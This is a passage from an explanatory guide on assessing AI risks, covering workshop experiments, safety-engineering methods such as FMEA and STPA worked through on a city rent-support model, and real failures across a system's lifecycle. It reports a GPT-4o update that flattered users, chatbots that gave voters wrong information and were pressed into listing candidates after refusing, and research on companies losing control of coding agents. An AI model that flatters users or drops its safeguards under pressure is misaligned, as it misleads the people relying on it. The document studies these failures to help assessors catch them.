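For the chatbot, the differences in plausibility, probability, severity and engagement were statistically significant but modest, at 0.2 to 0.3 points on the five-point scales. The risks were no more novel. The AI-assisted teams produced 242 ideas, including benefits and safeguards as well as risks, which was 48% more than the other teams' 163.

For the kidney system, only the specificity of the risks improved significantly. The proposed safeguards also scored slightly higher for effectiveness (3.85 against 3.68), while the benefits became less specific to the system. Govers and colleagues report 22% more ideas with AI, but the counts in their results, 138 with AI and 98 without, give an increase of 41%. Most of the extra ideas were safeguards.

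Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, so the tool mostly supplemented people's own work. Teams turned to it when they were stuck or short of time. The researchers also noticed that the risks people raised tended to be more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do.

Govers and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. This may be right, but nobody in the kidney workshops came from health or life sciences, so the experiment cannot show what the tool would do for transplant doctors. Also, only one team worked on each combination of system, method and AI help, so a difference in skill between teams would look like an effect of the tool.

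The participants' own feelings are harder to interpret. In the chatbot workshops, people with AI help were less anxious (1.77 against 2.47 on a five-point scale), more confident about assessing risks (3.80 against 3.03), and more comfortable with using the chatbot themselves or recommending it (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count all of these differences as improvements. But the chatbot was the same for everyone, and an exercise meant to find its dangers left the AI-assisted teams more comfortable with it than the others. Perhaps they had seen good safeguards, or perhaps they were relieved to have a full board. One participant said that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short. An organisation that wants its product approved should be wary of treating this comfort as evidence of safety.

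### An experiment with simulated stakeholders

Zhou and colleagues used AI before the workshop to prepare the list of risks that people start from. Their system begins with five roles, such as developer, user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names other roles that the chatbot affects. It then does the same for the new roles, until no more appear or the system reaches a set limit. The system then links the roles in a network. In each round, a simulated stakeholder reads the risks that its neighbours raised in the previous round and adds its own.

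The network that worked best was a "small world", with tight clusters of related roles and a few links between them. The researchers got the most novel risks when they ranked the roles by *betweenness*, a measure of how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. A parent, for example, connected family life with schools and technology.

For comparison, the researchers matched the system's output to 244 risks that Govers and colleagues had collected from 45 AI practitioners in chatbot workshops. Five outside experts had rated these risks.

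| How the AI generated the risks | Novelty (1–5) |
|---|---|
| A single model acting as an expert | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, without the network design | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five starting roles only | 2.36 |
| Random network, expanded list of roles | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, expanded list of roles | 3.48 |

The three networks in the table all used the betweenness ranking. The best one beat the single model by about 1.2 points, and a combined score for plausibility, severity and other qualities also rose, from 3.29 to 3.99. The longer list of roles made a bigger difference than the shape of the network, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise. The longer list added 1.12 points to the small-world network's score, while the small-world network beat a random one by only 0.26. A facilitator can also lengthen the list without AI, by asking everyone in the room who else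 the system affects and then asking the same about each new name.

The novelty scores have a serious limitation. Only 108 of the 244 practitioner risks matched anything from the system, and the researchers scored only those matches, so an idea that no practitioner had thought of received no credit. The scores measure how well the system picked out the practitioners' less obvious ideas, not whether it had any new ones. The simulated parent's top-scoring risk was unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, which the researchers acknowledge was already in the literature.

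They then tested the lists with forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, who formed 11 teams and built Futures Wheels about the chatbot. Five teams first read a list of the practitioners' risks, and six read an equally long list from the simulated network. Teams that read the simulated network's list found 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 risks in the first ring, so the whole difference came from the second ring (8.7 against 5.2) and the third (7.2 against 5.2). Teams with the simulated network's list also found more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4 per team), but fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 against 1.5).

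A gain of about a third is substantial, but Zhou and colleagues report no significance tests for these 11 teams and no quality ratings for the extra risks. The extra risks were also in the outer rings, where raters in the earlier study had found risks less plausible. Since every team started from a list, the experiment cannot show whether a list works better than a blank board. The wording of the lists may also have affected the results. The practitioners' list included entries as general as difficulty in legislating, while the simulated list included a chatbot that misses signs of a crisis, which makes it much easier to think of consequences.

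In both experiments, raters judged how plausible or severe a risk sounded, or the researchers counted how many risks a team wrote down. Nobody checked whether the harms later happened, or whether a company changed its product because of the workshop. A familiar, well-worded risk could score highly on most of these measures and still be of little use. The studies also share an author, a type of product and some workshops, so they do not independently confirm each other.

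Zhou and colleagues want the simulation used only to prepare for work with real people. They say organisations must not give its output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from the people affected. In the rent scheme, a simulated tenant could help the city decide whom to invite, but the city would still have to invite actual tenants.

AI can also help write up the results. Choong and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in US financial services about six uses of AI and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 expand these into 107 scenarios. The model wrote the titles and one-sentence descriptions first, then the users, benefits and risks, and finally the full narrative. Two researchers checked and approved each stage by hand before the model started the next. The city could do the same with its workshop notes, as long as a caseworker checks the scenarios. For example, a model might well write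 that somebody phoned Denise the day after the flag, and a caseworker would know that nobody makes that call.

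## Tracing how failures happen with safety engineering methods

Participants in the city's workshop traced one tenant's money to show how a wrong flag could leave her behind on her rent. But people in a workshop can only describe what they think of, and they tend to skip dull details, such as what happens if a file transfer fails on a Sunday. Safety engineers start from the system's structure instead. They list its parts, or the people and software that control it, and ask the same questions about each one.

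A *forward* method traces the effects of a fault, such as an out-of-date payroll record, while a *backward* method traces the causes of a harm, such as a tenant falling into arrears. Engineering papers such as *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* call the first inductive reasoning and the second deductive reasoning.

For example, that 2025 paper on control rooms for remotely operated ships classes event trees as inductive. Working forward can turn up harms that nobody had thought of, along with many faults that hurt no one. Working backward keeps the team focused on harms that matter, but the team has to name each harm first.

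| Method | Direction | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Forward | A list of components or steps, and the job of each | A table of failure modes, with effects, causes and priority scores |
| Fault tree | Backward | One harm | The combinations of causes that can produce it |
| Event tree | Forward | One starting event | The different outcomes that can follow |
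| Bow-tie diagram | Both | One event, placed in the middle | Its causes and consequences, with the safeguards on each path |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Backward | The losses to prevent, and who controls what | Unsafe actions, the reasons for them, and safety requirements |

### FMEA, one component at a time

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide FMEA into seven steps:

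1. List what each component, or each step of a process, has to do.
2. Identify the ways in which it could fail to do that.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and rate how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Work out how anyone would notice, and rate that from 1 (almost certain to notice) to 10 (almost certain to miss it).
6. Multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number*.
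7. Decide what to do about each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

Part of the city's table might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Component and its job | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll feed: list applicants' current jobs | Lists a job that has ended | The model flags an eligible tenant | Records arrive only every three months | 6 × 8 × 7 = 336 |
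| Payment system: release money when a caseworker clears a flag | Keeps holding the money | A cleared tenant still gets nothing | A status update goes missing between two systems | 8 × 2 × 6 = 96 |
| Caseworker's screen: show why the model flagged the file | Shows no reason | The caseworker has to search the file, and the queue grows | A software update drops a field | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 |
| Payroll feed: deliver new records every quarter | Delivers nothing | The model uses even older records | A file transfer fails | 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 |

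The city would start with the ended jobs. The scores are only a rough guide, though, because multiplying ratings treats ranks as quantities.

The payroll feed appears twice in the table because it must both deliver records on schedule and list each person's current jobs. In Denise's case, it failed only at the second function. A team that copied the feed's function from the data contract might write down only the delivery schedule and miss the most important row in the table.

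FMEA suits people who know a process well, even if they don't know how the model works inside. Its main weakness is that it considers failures one at a time. If two components each do their job but cause harm together, the table has no obvious row for it. Practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues also pointed out that FMEA gives no systematic way to consider how people interact with a model.

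### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

To draw a fault tree, the team puts one harm at the top and asks what would have to happen to cause it. It joins the causes with AND, if the harm needs all of them, or OR, if any one is enough. For a tenant like Denise, the tree could be:

- An eligible tenant's support arrives after her rent is due. This needs all of the following (AND):
  - The model flags her application by mistake.
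  - The payment system holds her money during the check.
  - The check finishes too late, for any of these reasons (OR):
    - The queue is too long.
    - Caseworkers take files without looking at rent dates.
    - Nobody tells her what proof to send.

Removing any one of the three main branches prevents this harm. If the city pays tenants during the check, for instance, the length of the queue no longer affects Denise's June rent. Shortening the queue is less reliable, because the check could still finish late for another reason.

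The team needs to know the system well and draw a new tree for each harm. It can also miss a cause, because the method doesn't guarantee that the branches under an OR gate are complete.

An event tree works forward from an event to its possible outcomes. The city could start with "the model flags an eligible tenant" and ask whether a caseworker finishes the check before the rent is due. If so, the tenant gets her money in time. If not, the next question is whether a housing officer offers an emergency payment, and then whether the landlord waives the late charge. For Denise, the answer is "no" at all three points, and she ends up with a €45 charge and a loan.

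If the city had a probability for each answer, it could also estimate how likely each outcome is. But each extra yes-or-no question can double the number of paths, so ten questions could produce 1,024 paths. Teams usually cut the ones that make no sense, such as an emergency payment to someone who already has her money.

In a bow-tie diagram, the unwanted event is the knot, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend it as a simple way to look at safeguards that prevent the event or limit the damage. For the city, the knot could be "we are holding an eligible tenant's money". A check on the age of the payroll record would go on the left, while sorting the queue by rent date and offering emergency payments would go on the right.

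The drawing is quick to make and easy to explain to a manager, but it can make safeguards look more independent than they are. If the team leader and the housing officer both take rent dates from the application form, one wrong date defeats both safeguards. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that AI agents that check one another's work tend to fail together when they are built on the same model, so adding another may provide little protection.

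All three diagrams work best when the harm has a clear trigger. If caseworkers check files a little less carefully each month because most flags turn out to be wrong, nothing fails on a particular day, so a team would struggle to choose a starting event. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set these diagrams aside partly for this reason in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, their study of how a company could gradually lose control of its AI agents. They also set aside FMEA because it deals with the failures of individual components.

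### STPA: who controls what

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, based STPA on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can occur even when no part is broken. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, a 2026 study of a medical robot, notes that many safety problems now come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. Analysts therefore draw the system as a set of *controllers*, meaning people, organisations or software that direct something else, and ask when each controller's actions would be unsafe.

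**Losses and hazards.** The team first lists what the people affected could lose. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) extends this beyond death and injury to losses such as privacy or creativity. The city lists three losses: an eligible household falls behind on rent, an eligible household gets no support, and the city pays somebody who does not qualify. The city then lists the hazards, which are the conditions that could lead to these losses: holding an eligible tenant's money past the rent date, refusing an eligible tenant, and paying an application that contains a disqualifying error.

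**The control structure.** Next, the team draws who directs whom and what each controller finds out afterwards. Suppose the team leader gives caseworkers a daily quota:

| Controller | What it does | What it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the scheme | Sets staffing and targets for the team leader | Monthly totals of decisions and errors found |
| Team leader | Sets a quota of four decisions a day for each caseworker | Each caseworker's daily total |
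| Caseworker | Clears a flag, or upholds it and refuses support | Nothing after the decision, because another office hears appeals |
| Model | Flags an application, which makes the payment system hold the money | Nothing until the software company updates it |

The last column already shows a problem. Nobody in the table learns whether a refusal was right.

**Unsafe control actions.** The team then takes each action and asks whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to do it at all, to do it too early or too late, or to stop too soon or carry on too long. The answers depend on the circumstances:

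| Action | How it becomes unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker upholds a flag | Does not do so when the application contains a disqualifying error | The city pays somebody who does not qualify |
| Caseworker upholds a flag | Does so before the tenant has had a chance to send proof | The city refuses an eligible tenant |
| Caseworker clears a flag | Does so after the rent is due | The city holds money for too long |
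| Payment system holds money | Carries on past the rent date | The city holds money for too long |

Finally, the team asks why a sensible person or a working machine would act this way. For human operators, the mammography study lists missing or late feedback, a wrong understanding of the system, and poor instructions among the reasons. All three could affect a caseworker. She never hears about successful appeals, her screen does not show the age of the payroll record, and her manual lets her decide on "available records" without saying how long to wait for proof.

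### A harm with nothing broken

With a quota of four decisions each per day, two caseworkers would get through 2,000 flagged files in 250 working days. But an open file does not count towards the quota, and clearing a flag like Denise's means phoning her and waiting for a letter from the bakery. To uphold the flag, a caseworker only has to cite the payroll record. A caseworker who is one decision short late in the afternoon could meet the quota by upholding Denise's flag and refusing her application.

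Denise loses support she is entitled to even though every part of the system did its job. The feed delivered its records on time, the model found a real mismatch in the data, and the payment system held the money as instructed. The caseworker followed the manual and met her quota.

If caseworkers wrongly upheld one in twenty of the 1,520 mistaken flags, 76 eligible households would lose their support. The city's figures would look better, because it records every upheld flag as an error found. That count would rise from 480 to 556, and the apparent share of correct flags from 24% to 27.8%. If the software company then trained the model on these decisions, the model could learn to flag more tenants like Denise.

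STPA turns such findings into requirements. For instance, a caseworker must give the tenant time to reply before upholding a flag on payroll data alone, and the team leader must see how many refusals are overturned on appeal.

A careful team could have reached the same conclusion with FMEA by treating the caseworker as a component that might make a wrong decision, but it would be easy to write "human error" under causes and "more training" under actions. In STPA, the team members have to look at who directs the caseworker, which leads them to the quota.

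STPA also takes a lot of work when the diagram is detailed, because the four questions apply to every action in it. The method does not estimate likelihood, so the city cannot use it to decide whether the quota matters more than the old payroll data. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon add that a diagram of control and feedback is poor at capturing social influence. For example, Denise's neighbour never applies because of what he hears from her, not because of an instruction from anyone in the diagram, so his case was easier to find in the workshop.

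### Trying the methods on AI systems

Much of the early evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. For the 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed or studied the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Participants got five-minute introductions to FMEA and STPA, in varying order, and discussed how they might use them, though two interviews left no time for one of the methods. Many liked the structure, but one product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants had no safety engineering expertise and were giving first impressions, so the study is better evidence of obstacles to adoption than of how well the methods work.

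A year later, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, used both methods on a product that generates images from text. They analysed three stages of the product separately, using information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators.

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
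| Combining the model with its safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals do not mean much, because the lists were incomplete and the same researcher led both analyses. The contents of the lists are more useful. With both methods, the researchers noticed that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. They found only with STPA that the team responsible for ethics might send its filter requirements to the product team too late. An FMEA of the filter would not normally cover delays between teams.

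Each analysis covered one stage and took 10 to 12 hours, so all six took 60 to 72 hours. Many organisations could spare that much time, but the total excludes the interviews and workshops, which the researchers had already done. They describe the results as illustrative, and a full analysis would take longer.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then tried STPA on three kinds of AI: a model that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns how much insulin to give, and image generators. They drew nine control diagrams and found that the basic steps still worked, with some changes. For example, a component's role could depend on the organisation. The sepsis model advises doctors if the hospital lets them ignore its alerts, but it is effectively in control if the hospital requires them to follow the alerts.

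The researchers also describe how the sepsis model could pass an audit for accuracy and fairness and still contribute to a baby's death, if a doctor trusts a wrong alert too much or misunderstands a correct one. This is a plausible argument for looking at the whole system, but they did not test it by running such an audit and checking what it missed.

More recent work has moved on to agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. All three tools work properly and there is no attacker, but using them together reveals private medical information.

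The researchers adapted STPA to derive a requirement that the agent must not include private details without the user's permission. They turned this into a precise rule about which data can reach the email tool, then tested it in Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for violations. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rule and found none with it, within the limits of the search. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rule. This is stronger evidence than a list of concerns, but the rule depends on correct labels and will not protect the medical appointment if the system labels it as public.

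Carlucci and colleagues applied three system-level methods to an imaginary AI company, based on public documents, whose coding agents can change the company's own software. In addition to STPA, they used STECA to look for gaps in an early description of how an organisation will control a system, and FRAM to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into a problem.

The methods produced different findings. With STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in public documents, such as the lack of a named person or body with the power to pause or restrict the agents. STPA showed how a correct response could come too late to help. With FRAM, they found that safeguards could weaken gradually through routine work. An organisation that used only one method would probably have missed some of these problems. However, real companies may have filled the gaps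 internally. The researchers also say that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

That variation makes it hard to treat the output as complete. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. None of these studies followed a system to see whether the predicted failures occurred, so they show that the methods identify plausible problems, but not that using them prevents harm.

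### Using AI to do the analysis

Language models can do some of the work of STPA. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help apply the method to an app that recommends walking trails. They listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses those groups could suffer and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

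One hazard, which developers could easily overlook, was that the app might send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. Another was that the app had no central dashboard, which sounds more like a missing feature. A person still has to separate the real hazards from the missing features, and the researchers explored safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards. Their experiment shows that AI can produce a long list with very little effort, but not that the list is complete or that anyone has time to deal with it.

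The AI tool can introduce its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to this kind of tool and identifies problems such as a missing record of what the model did, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors. If the city used such a tool, it should at least keep the model's original output and have a caseworker check the control diagram, because a mistake in the diagram would affect every later step.

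### The missing parts list

A more basic objection to these methods is that nobody can list the parts of a model's learned behaviour and say what each one does, as an engineer can with the valves and pipes in a water system. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, write that developers lack "a complete, first-principles blueprint" of an advanced model's internal logic. One of the researchers interviewed in 2022 similarly said that a large model's functions are spread across the network with no clear boundaries between them.

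Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concludes that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic. For example, the city's model is liable to wrongly flag every tenant who has left a second job since the last payroll update, rather than tenants at random, and replacing the server would not help. Khlaaf recommends methods that cover the whole system and a precise description of the conditions in which the AI should work.

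Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, think FMEA can still be useful if people apply it differently. They treat unsupported answers, out-of-date memory and unsafe actions as failure modes. They accept that listing components is not enough, and extend the analysis to an agent's conduct and the organisation around it. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an old procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, even though no single component appears to have failed.

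Rismani, Dobbe and Moon answer the objection more directly. They draw the system's boundaries around things that people can control, such as collecting data, choosing a model, setting a filter and acting on the output, so the analysis doesn't require looking inside the model. In the city's case, an analyst can see that the payment system holds money, or that the quota rewards quick refusals, without knowing how the model calculates its score.

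This works well for the rent model because it can do only two things to an application, flag it or leave it alone, and the city can examine the consequences of both. The diagram doesn't show which tenants the model will wrongly flag, so the city also needs to run tests on real applications. *RL-STPA* (2026) makes the related point that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of STPA for behaviour that a system learns by trial and error, because they can no longer match each step to an engineered component.

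The reply is weaker for a general-purpose agent, which can act in ways that nobody has listed. Doshi and colleagues therefore focus on agents with one narrow task and enforce the rules outside the model. For an agent with broad access, analysts can still map who could stop it, but their list of unsafe actions will probably be incomplete.

The analysis also stops being valid when the system changes. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that updates, retraining and new uses could outpace existing safeguards. If the software company retrained the city's model on new data, the model might flag different people while the control diagram stayed the same.

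## What can fail at each stage from design to retirement

The city's control diagram describes the rent scheme at one moment, after officials had chosen a rule and the software company had chosen its data. Later, someone will update the model, and eventually someone will switch it off. Each of these stages has its own typical failures.

Many failures start at a handover between stages. In one example from asabuncuoglu13's *Extending AI Failure Modes*, a developer finds a condition in which the model fails but never records it for the people who approve its use.

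The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects 2,206 proposed measures from 47 frameworks and sorts them by lifecycle stage, but it doesn't show which ones work. Real failures are a useful check on such lists, but they give a biased picture because few organisations publicise faults they caught in time, and almost any fault looks obvious in hindsight. It is fairer to ask whether people had the information they needed to spot the fault at the time, and whether it would be sensible to check for that fault in any system of that kind.

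### Design: Robodebt

At the design stage, an organisation decides what rule the system will apply and who has to prove what. The rule may be unlawful, or it may suit the average person but fail people with less regular lives. Testing whether the software follows the rule will not reveal either problem.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. But benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight.

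A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a student benefit for the other half. Her yearly income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. If that average is treated as her actual earnings, she appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing. She then appears to have hidden A$6,500 and may receive a debt notice.

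A witness who prepared an expert report for the commission made the same point in The Conversation. Averaging assumed that many people had stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for anyone without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019. The scheme ended in 2020, and the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims that year. The commission's 2023 report recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.

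A group that worked through one casual worker's year could have found this fault with a calculator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions struck down income averaging while the scheme was still running. The commission also heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. A scenario exercise would therefore have exposed the problem but might well have changed nothing.

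So the evidence at the end of design should include written legal advice on the rule itself and a record of who raised objections and who answered them, as well as worked examples for people with irregular lives. The city's rule has a similar weakness, since it treats a job from March as if the tenant still had it in May. The difference is that a caseworker checks the file before the city refuses anyone.

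### Data: cost as a stand-in for need

Data can be out of date, leave people out or contain mistakes. A less visible problem arises when developers cannot measure what they care about and use a *proxy*, something related that is easier to measure.

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use an algorithm to choose those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm's developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year, assuming that sicker people cost more to treat.

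Sicker patients do cost more on average, but the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because the score was based on predicted costs, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Correcting this gap would have raised the Black share of patients above that score from 17.7% to 46.5%.

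The usual checks would have missed the problem because the algorithm did not use race and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Human oversight did not help much either. Doctors had a say in who joined, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

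It is unclear whether a workshop could have found this. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer said that nobody caught it, including the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors. In fairness to them, predicting cost was normal practice, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it.

Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. If a group had asked who might be very ill and still cost little, someone who knew this could have identified the problem, though measuring its size required medical records linked to the scores. By the end of this stage, the file should state what the proxy measures and compare it with the real target for each affected group.

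The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In that experiment, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients who had the same scores, fell by 84%. The paper describes plans to include improvements in a future version, so the 84% reduction was not measured in hospitals using a corrected product.

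### Testing: the Epic sepsis model

A model can pass its tests because the test patients differ from the patients it will be used on, or because the developer chose a convenient definition of success. Buyers are particularly exposed to both problems because they often see only the developer's figures.

Epic, a medical records software company, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

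They measured its *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

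Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or hospitals.

The city could run into the same problem. If the software company counts every upheld flag as correct, it will include the cases where hurried caseworkers refused eligible tenants, and so overestimate the model's accuracy.

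Epic's first version performed very differently at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could have asked in a workshop what would happen if the model did worse on its own patients than on the developer's, even though it could not fairly be expected to predict the 0.63. The same question is worth asking about any purchased model.

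A hospital can test a sepsis model in a silent trial, running it without showing staff the alerts and then comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. Before launch, the hospital should have results from local data, based on its own definition of sepsis, that include the number of false alarms for each correct one.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version trains on each hospital's own data and uses a consensus clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. That is a large improvement, though results still varied between institutions and staff still faced many false alarms. The study recommends that each hospital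 test the model locally.

### Deployment: chatbots and the 2026 midterms

At launch, the system people use can differ from the one assessed. Staff may lack the training assumed in the plan, or users may write in a language that nobody tested. A company may also offer the same model through several routes without the same safeguards on each.

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a non-profit tested seven AI services with common voter questions taken from Google's search suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time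 in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

NPR covered the findings in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the testers had done some of the research through its *API*, which lets other companies' software use the model. The non-profit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). That comparison was internal, so the dispute remains unresolved.

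Both explanations should worry an assessor. If the API lacked the safeguards, voters could get the same wrong answers from apps that other companies built on it. If the web answers were just as bad, the safeguards on Claude's own site were not preventing the errors.

In 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* noted that developer connections (APIs) don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* also reported that Anthropic and Meta had said they did not extend their chatbots' election safeguards to their APIs. Anthropic may have changed its practice since then, but given these reports, a team preparing for the 2026 election could reasonably have asked what a voter would see through each route. Asking could have exposed a missing safeguard, but measuring the error rate required actual test questions.

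Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told Proof News that companies should at least disclose which guardrails they provide and which they leave to developers. The evidence at launch should therefore list every way to access the model, the safeguards active on each, and separate test results for each.

A safeguard may fail even when it is in the right place. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, four of them produced lists of candidates, often because the tester claimed to be in a hurry.

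An assessment can also misjudge how many people will be exposed. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that 0.51% of US conversations on its Claude.ai app in one sample week were about elections or voting. The company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share on Election Day at more than 5%, so an assessment based on the ordinary week would have underestimated it about tenfold.

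Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said it had updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to better handle requests for voting advice, but those instructions do not apply to apps that other companies build with the API.

### Change: the GPT-4o update

An update can fix one problem and create another, and staff may approve it because the figures they follow still look good. A retrained rent model could leave the city's totals unchanged, at 2,000 applications flagged and 480 errors found, but shift the 1,520 wrong flags onto different tenants, such as people who work irregular hours.

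On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had made several changes, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

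Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test specifically for flattery, and it released the update because the other results were positive.

OpenAI had more warning than the hospitals that used the cost-based algorithm. Its staff had already discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

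A scenario exercise could have started with the new training signal. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he is about to send his sister a furious message and asks whether it is justified. He will probably give a thumbs-up if the chatbot agrees with him. A team would need only a few such examples to see that it should test for flattery. It is much less certain that the team could have predicted how strongly the combined changes would affect the model.

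Before a change goes live, the organisation should compare how the old and new versions handle the same cases, including behaviour that its usual measures do not cover. It also needs a tested way to restore the previous version. OpenAI had one, and fully withdrawing the change took about a day. Afterwards, the company said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when other results were good. Monitoring includes deciding in advance which changes require a new assessment.

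### Retirement: the sale of Character.AI

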